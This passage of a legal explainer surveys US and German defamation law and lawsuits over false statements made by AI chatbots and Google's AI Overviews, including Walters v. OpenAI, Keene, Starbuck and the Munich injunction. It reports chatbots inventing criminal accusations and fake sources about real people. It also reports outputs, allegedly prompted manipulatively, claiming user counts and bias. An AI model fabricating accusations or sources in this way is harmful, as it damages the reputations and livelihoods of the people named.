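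Perault shares some of these fears, though he believes Section 230 does not protect chatbots. Miers quotes his warning that companies could end up changing their products from state to state or withdrawing them from some states.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh describes what he considers perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. The first stab theory holds that a chatbot's answer is a useful starting point that the user should then check. The law already encourages people to report suspected child abuse to the police, even if they may be wrong, because the police will investigate. Under the theory, a chatbot might deserve similar protection.

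He rejects the idea because he doubts that users will investigate. A patient who sees a false malpractice finding against a doctor will probably just choose another doctor. Each patient loses little by switching, but together they could ruin the doctor's practice. The complaints that the law protects most also come with safeguards, such as penalties for lying and a hearing where the accused can respond, which a chatbot's answer lacks.

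Volokh replies that makers of cars and medicines face such costs too. Lawmakers sometimes cap damages, as they have for nuclear power plants, but they rarely abolish liability. He still considers negligence a "hard call", since one could argue that damage to a reputation is less serious than a car crash and calls for less protection.

### Between the two sides

John Goldberg, a tort law specialist at Harvard, reviewed Volokh's article for JOTWELL, a legal scholarship review site. He agrees that Section 230 usually won't protect AI companies and that disclaimers do not rule out liability, but he thinks most victims would struggle to win much. A job applicant who can prove that an employer rejected them because of a chatbot's false answer has a strong claim. Someone who only hears from a friend that a chatbot produces falsehoods about them, and doesn't know who else has seen the falsehoods,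 would find it hard to show that the company caused any loss. Disclaimers could make that harder, because a judge or jury may doubt that anyone relied on the answer.

Turley's position was much closer to that of the person who hears from a friend than to that of the job applicant.

Goldberg also expects politics to favour the companies. He writes that a "whiff" of possible liability in 1995 was enough to get Congress to protect the industry, and that a few large court awards could have the same effect again. Volokh worries about too much liability, but Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to worry about too little.

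Spence Purnell, a technology policy researcher, suggests a compromise in James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). He would normally give chatbots the protection of Section 230, on the ground that companies cannot answer for every sentence a program writes for millions of people. A company would lose that protection only if five conditions were all met:

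- The model invented the accusation and did not take it from an existing source.
- The user neither asked for the accusation nor supplied it.
- The company received a notice that identified the exact prompt and answer and explained why the answer was false.
- The person suffered actual harm.
- The company then failed to act within a reasonable time.

Purnell draws on Volokh's work, but his proposal would help fewer people. Volokh uses notice to prove actual malice and would let private individuals sue over careless design without giving notice. Purnell would require notice from everyone, so Goldberg's job applicant, who might learn of the false answer only after losing the job, would have no claim over that first answer.

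The Turley case shows how the conditions might work. ChatGPT invented the accusation, and Volokh did not ask for a false one. Turley's column gave the prompt and the answer and explained the errors, although Purnell would still have to decide whether a newspaper column counts as notice. But Turley would probably have failed the last two conditions, because there is little evidence of measurable harm and ChatGPT refused to answer when the Post's reporters tried the prompt again.

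Purnell says that when a chatbot repeats an existing claim, the victim should generally pursue the human who made it. That rule is hard to apply to Bing's answer, because Bing's source was Turley's own denial of the accusation.

Purnell offers his conditions as a possible reading of current law, but the statute's definition of a content provider doesn't include notice or harm, so Congress would probably have to add them. Purnell also doubts that heavy regulation makes sense when hallucinations are becoming less common.

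The two sides still disagree on four points. The first is whether an ordinary reader would believe a chatbot, which depends on how people use these products and may change as the products improve. The second is what a disclaimer does. OpenAI says it stops an answer from being a statement of fact, Volokh says it is only an admission that the answer might be wrong, and Goldberg thinks it mainly affects causation and damages. The third is whose knowledge counts. OpenAI asks whether an employee knew about the falsehood before the user saw it, while Volokh also asks what the company did once someone complained. The fourth is whether Section 230 applies at all, which Congress could settle by rewriting the statute.

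## What the courts have decided

By late 2026, no American court appears to have ordered an AI company to pay damages for a false statement its software generated. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a round-up by a Taiwanese firm that sells reputation services, traced five disputes up to 15 November 2026 and found no award in any. Volokh follows these lawsuits on The Volokh Conspiracy, and his count for American courts reached nine in 2026. Only one, Walters's suit against OpenAI, seems to have produced a ruling on the merits.

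Most of the other decisions concern whether a case may continue. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant asks the judge to end the case early, arguing that the claim would fail even if the alleged facts were true. The judge must accept those facts at this stage, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved anything. Summary judgment comes later, after both sides have gathered evidence, and ends the case without a trial.

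| Case | Court | Main decision so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia state court | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Federal court, Minnesota | Return to state court, January 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google | Munich Regional Court I | Preliminary injunction against Google, May 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware state court | Denial of Google's motion to dismiss, July 2026 |
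| Keene v. Google | Federal court, Illinois | Permission for most of the claim to proceed, September 2026 |

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two syndicated radio programmes and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation, a gun rights group. Walters was one of the group's media spokesmen.

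Riehl first gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, according to the ABA Journal. It also warned that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, according to AEI. After more queries, it wrote a summary anyway. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, and called him the foundation's treasurer, a post he had never held. Riehl found the answer suspicious, established within about an hour and a half that it was wrong, and never published it.

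Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes Walters's suit as apparently the first over defamatory chatbot output. According to Walters's brief, published by Law360 (2025), OpenAI filed three motions to dismiss. He amended his complaint after the first. A federal court denied the second and sent the case back to state court in Georgia, which denied the third in January 2024 without giving reasons. The two sides then gathered evidence, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Casón granted OpenAI summary judgment. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. Walters lost on the meaning of ChatGPT's answer, on fault and on damages, which Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes as independent grounds.

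To decide whether ChatGPT's answer had a defamatory meaning, Cason asked how "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" would have understood it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". He had also seen repeated disclaimers, and the lawsuit was more recent than the program's training data. Cason held that a reader who knew all this would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. She added that because Riehl did not believe the answer, it conveyed no defamatory meaning to him.

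Cason rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent merely because it knew ChatGPT could hallucinate. She held that this would amount to strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he offered no evidence of either.

Walters also had to prove actual malice because Cason found that he was a public figure. By his own account, his programme draws an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them, and Walters did not try to rebut this.

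The claim for damages failed largely because he conceded under questioning before trial that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law required. His concession also ruled out presumed damages, which would have required proof of actual malice anyway because the case involved a matter of public concern.

Goldman, a law professor who thinks Walters should never have sued, doubts that such a weak case can teach much. But he points out that if general disclaimers can defeat a libel claim, there is little point in anyone else suing. He also worries about judging negligence by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that practice and will always meet it, while a smaller rival might not. AEI sees the decision more favorably, as an incentive for companies to be open about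 their products' faults.

The order depends heavily on Riehl, who had more warnings than most users get. Turley would still have had a similar problem in Georgia, because Volokh, like Riehl, did not believe the answer ChatGPT gave him.

### Readers who were only using a search engine

Google has since cited the Walters decision in two cases, and both judges found it a poor match.

One of them concerns James Keene, a former FBI operative whose memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs. He then agreed to gather evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, in exchange for a pardon, and his conviction was later expunged. Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, falsely said that he was serving life without parole, in one version for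 murdering three women. The overviews may have confused him with Hall. They cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain these claims.

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let the claim proceed over three of the four overviews, in a ruling excerpted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He did not let it proceed over the fourth, which said only that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking".

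Google had argued, as Mealey's reported in January, that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts. The disclaimer warns that an overview "may include mistakes". Keene replied that no warning appeared when his lawyer ran test searches. Durkin could not settle that disagreement on a motion to dismiss, so he analysed the claim as if there had been no disclaimer, leaving open whether one would protect Google.

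Durkin was more definite about the difference between a chatbot and a search engine. Riehl had asked a language model for a piece of writing and received many signs that the result was unreliable, while someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Google called the overviews "starting points" for users to "dig deeper", which is close to the first-stab theory that Volokh rejects. Durkin thought a citation discourages users from digging deeper because it suggests that somebody has already done the checking. A user would discover the error only by opening the Wikipedia page, and many would see no reason to.

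The other case is in Delaware, where Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist known as Robby, is suing Google over statements by its chatbots. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, decided on 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court rejected Google's use of the Walters decision. Judge Adams noted that she had only a complaint, which never mentioned a disclaimer, while Cason had ruled on a full record of what Riehl saw and knew. Adams declined to accept the wording of Google's warnings without further proof because she could not tell which users had seen which warning. She also found that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement, so private disbelief like Riehl's, which badly hurt Walters's case in Georgia, would not by itself defeat a claim in Delaware.

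Delaware's test for surviving a motion to dismiss is unusually easy to meet. Adams asked only whether Starbuck could possibly win. Federal courts require the claim to be plausible, so Keene met a slightly higher standard.

### The 2,843,917 recipients

Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that Google's chatbots made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The statements falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, gave him a criminal record he does not have, and placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. He says the chatbots also invented sources for their claims. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

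Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show who received the statements. Starbuck says his children and colleagues did. He also describes two unnamed people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were real, and the other seemed to believe he had taken part in the riot.

Starbuck's largest figure came from Google's own chatbot, which, according to the complaint, generated a response saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that Starbuck could not describe its AI as a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its output for this figure. Adams answered that Google was in effect asking her to infer that the AI never gave true answers, when at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. It was at least possible that the software tracked its users, had counted them correctly and had not been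 manipulated into giving the figure.

Outside that procedural setting, the number deserves very little trust. A language model can invent an exact figure as easily as a newspaper quotation, and the opinion doesn't show that Google's chatbots can look up what they have told other people. Starbuck can now request Google's records, which might show how many users received these statements. Adams warned that he may find it hard to prove who received them.

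### What Google knew

For this motion, Starbuck accepts that he is a public figure and must prove actual malice. He will have to show that the people at Google responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and Adams found almost no case law on who those people would be when a chatbot produced the statement.

Starbuck's evidence is a series of complaints. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged the company's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini product that month. Starbuck wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both letters reached its legal department. The first of the 22 statements came two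 days after the second letter.

This is the main factual difference from the Walters case, where no evidence showed that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer. It also resembles the situation Volokh designed notice-and-blocking for. When Starbuck sued, Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that continuing to publish after such notice might count as actual malice on the part of "Google the company (not on the part of the AI)".

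Google pointed out that Starbuck had not said what the letters contained and had sent them to lawyers instead of the engineers who manage the system. Adams replied that Google hadn't produced the letters either. They might have identified the same false claims, and the legal department might have passed them to people who could have acted but did nothing. Google also said that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding authority that required this in a complaint. He may still have to explain it later, because a company that tried and failed to block a false claim is in a better position than one that ignored a letter about it.

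Adams also accepted a stranger piece of evidence, Starbuck's allegation that the AI produced output admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before any evidence was in, that the software could examine its own design and report on it accurately. The output has the same weakness as the user count, and Google says manipulative prompts produced it. The letters are much better evidence because Google received them regardless of the chatbot's output.

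Keene's case now also depends on notice. He complained to Google three times in 2025, and he says the company apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. On 14 October 2026 he filed an amended complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an overview again stated that he was "serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina". That is almost word for word one of the false statements in his original suit.

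If Keene can prove this, Google will find it hard to explain, because a known false claim is easy to filter when the wording barely changes. Some of his newer examples are less clear-cut. In September 2026 an overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies this, but he pleaded guilty to a drug offence, and a court may have to decide how far the description departs from the truth. As a limited public figure, he also has to prove actual malice. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

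Adams did not decide the largest legal questions, including whether an AI's output can be defamatory, which Google assumed for the purposes of its motion. She wrote that the motion did not require "a deep dive" into the novel issues, and the Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026) says she "punted" on them. Google challenged only publication, actual malice and damages. It did not raise Section 230, and none of Cason's three grounds in Georgia involved it either.

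### Proof of loss

Google told Adams that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume damage from a libel. She held that he had alleged enough damage even under that rule, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck says he has received death threats and fears an attack on himself or his family in revenge for things he never did.

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, alleges losses that are easier to count. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company sued in March 2025, and its complaint describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000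 contract even after the chief executive assured them the claims were false. Google's AI Overview cited numerous sources, but according to the complaint, none contained the accusation.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls this suit considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss. If Wolf River is not a public figure, it would have to prove only negligence, and its evidence could show a jury how much money the falsehood cost it.

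The only significant ruling so far concerned a deadline. Google wanted to move the case to federal court, which large corporate defendants usually prefer. It had 30 days to do so from when it could tell that more than $75,000 was at stake. Wolf River had served its complaint on 14 March 2025 with a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages for 2024 alone. Google filed its notice on 9 June, after Wolf River had raised its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the letter had started the 30-day period, and sent the case back to the Minnesota court. He did not consider whether the overview was defamatory, and the Taiwanese round-up found no later ruling on that question.

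In his amended complaint, Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and "$250.000.000" further on, with full stops instead of commas. He does not explain why the two amounts differ.

Two other well-known disputes ended without a judgment. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had joined the Capitol riot, and settled that August for an undisclosed sum and a role advising the company on political bias and hallucinations. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, gave up the idea in 2024, mainly because of the cost.

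### The Munich injunction

A German court has gone further than any of the American ones. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I, in case 26 O 869/26, ordered Google to stop repeating false statements about two publishing companies. When users searched for the publishers' names with the word "scam", an AI Overview said the business was known for dubious practices and described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent changes of name. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The autocomplete suggestion weakens the argument that a user who asks a leading question is responsible for the answer.

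Google wanted its AI Overview treated like ordinary search results, for which German law does not require a search engine to check other people's content in advance. The court refused, holding that an AI Overview is Google's "own content attributable to it" (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). A list of results shows links and extracts from other sites, while the overview had answered the question directly, in its own words and structure. Volokh makes much the same distinction under Section 230. Vetrugno (2026), in the Oxford law blog post *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of direct liability the unusual part of the decision.

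According to the trade magazine Security Management, the court also held that statements in an AI Overview have no free speech protection because an algorithm produces them. Google faces a fine if it disobeys the order.

The publishers had asked for an order to stop, not for compensation, so the court did not have to decide their financial losses from the falsehood. The court rejected part of their application, and one of the two publishers has to pay 10% of the court fees, according to the official text of the judgment from LG München I (2026).

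The injunction is provisional. Google said it would appeal and stressed that the decision was "not yet final". No ruling on an appeal appears to have followed.
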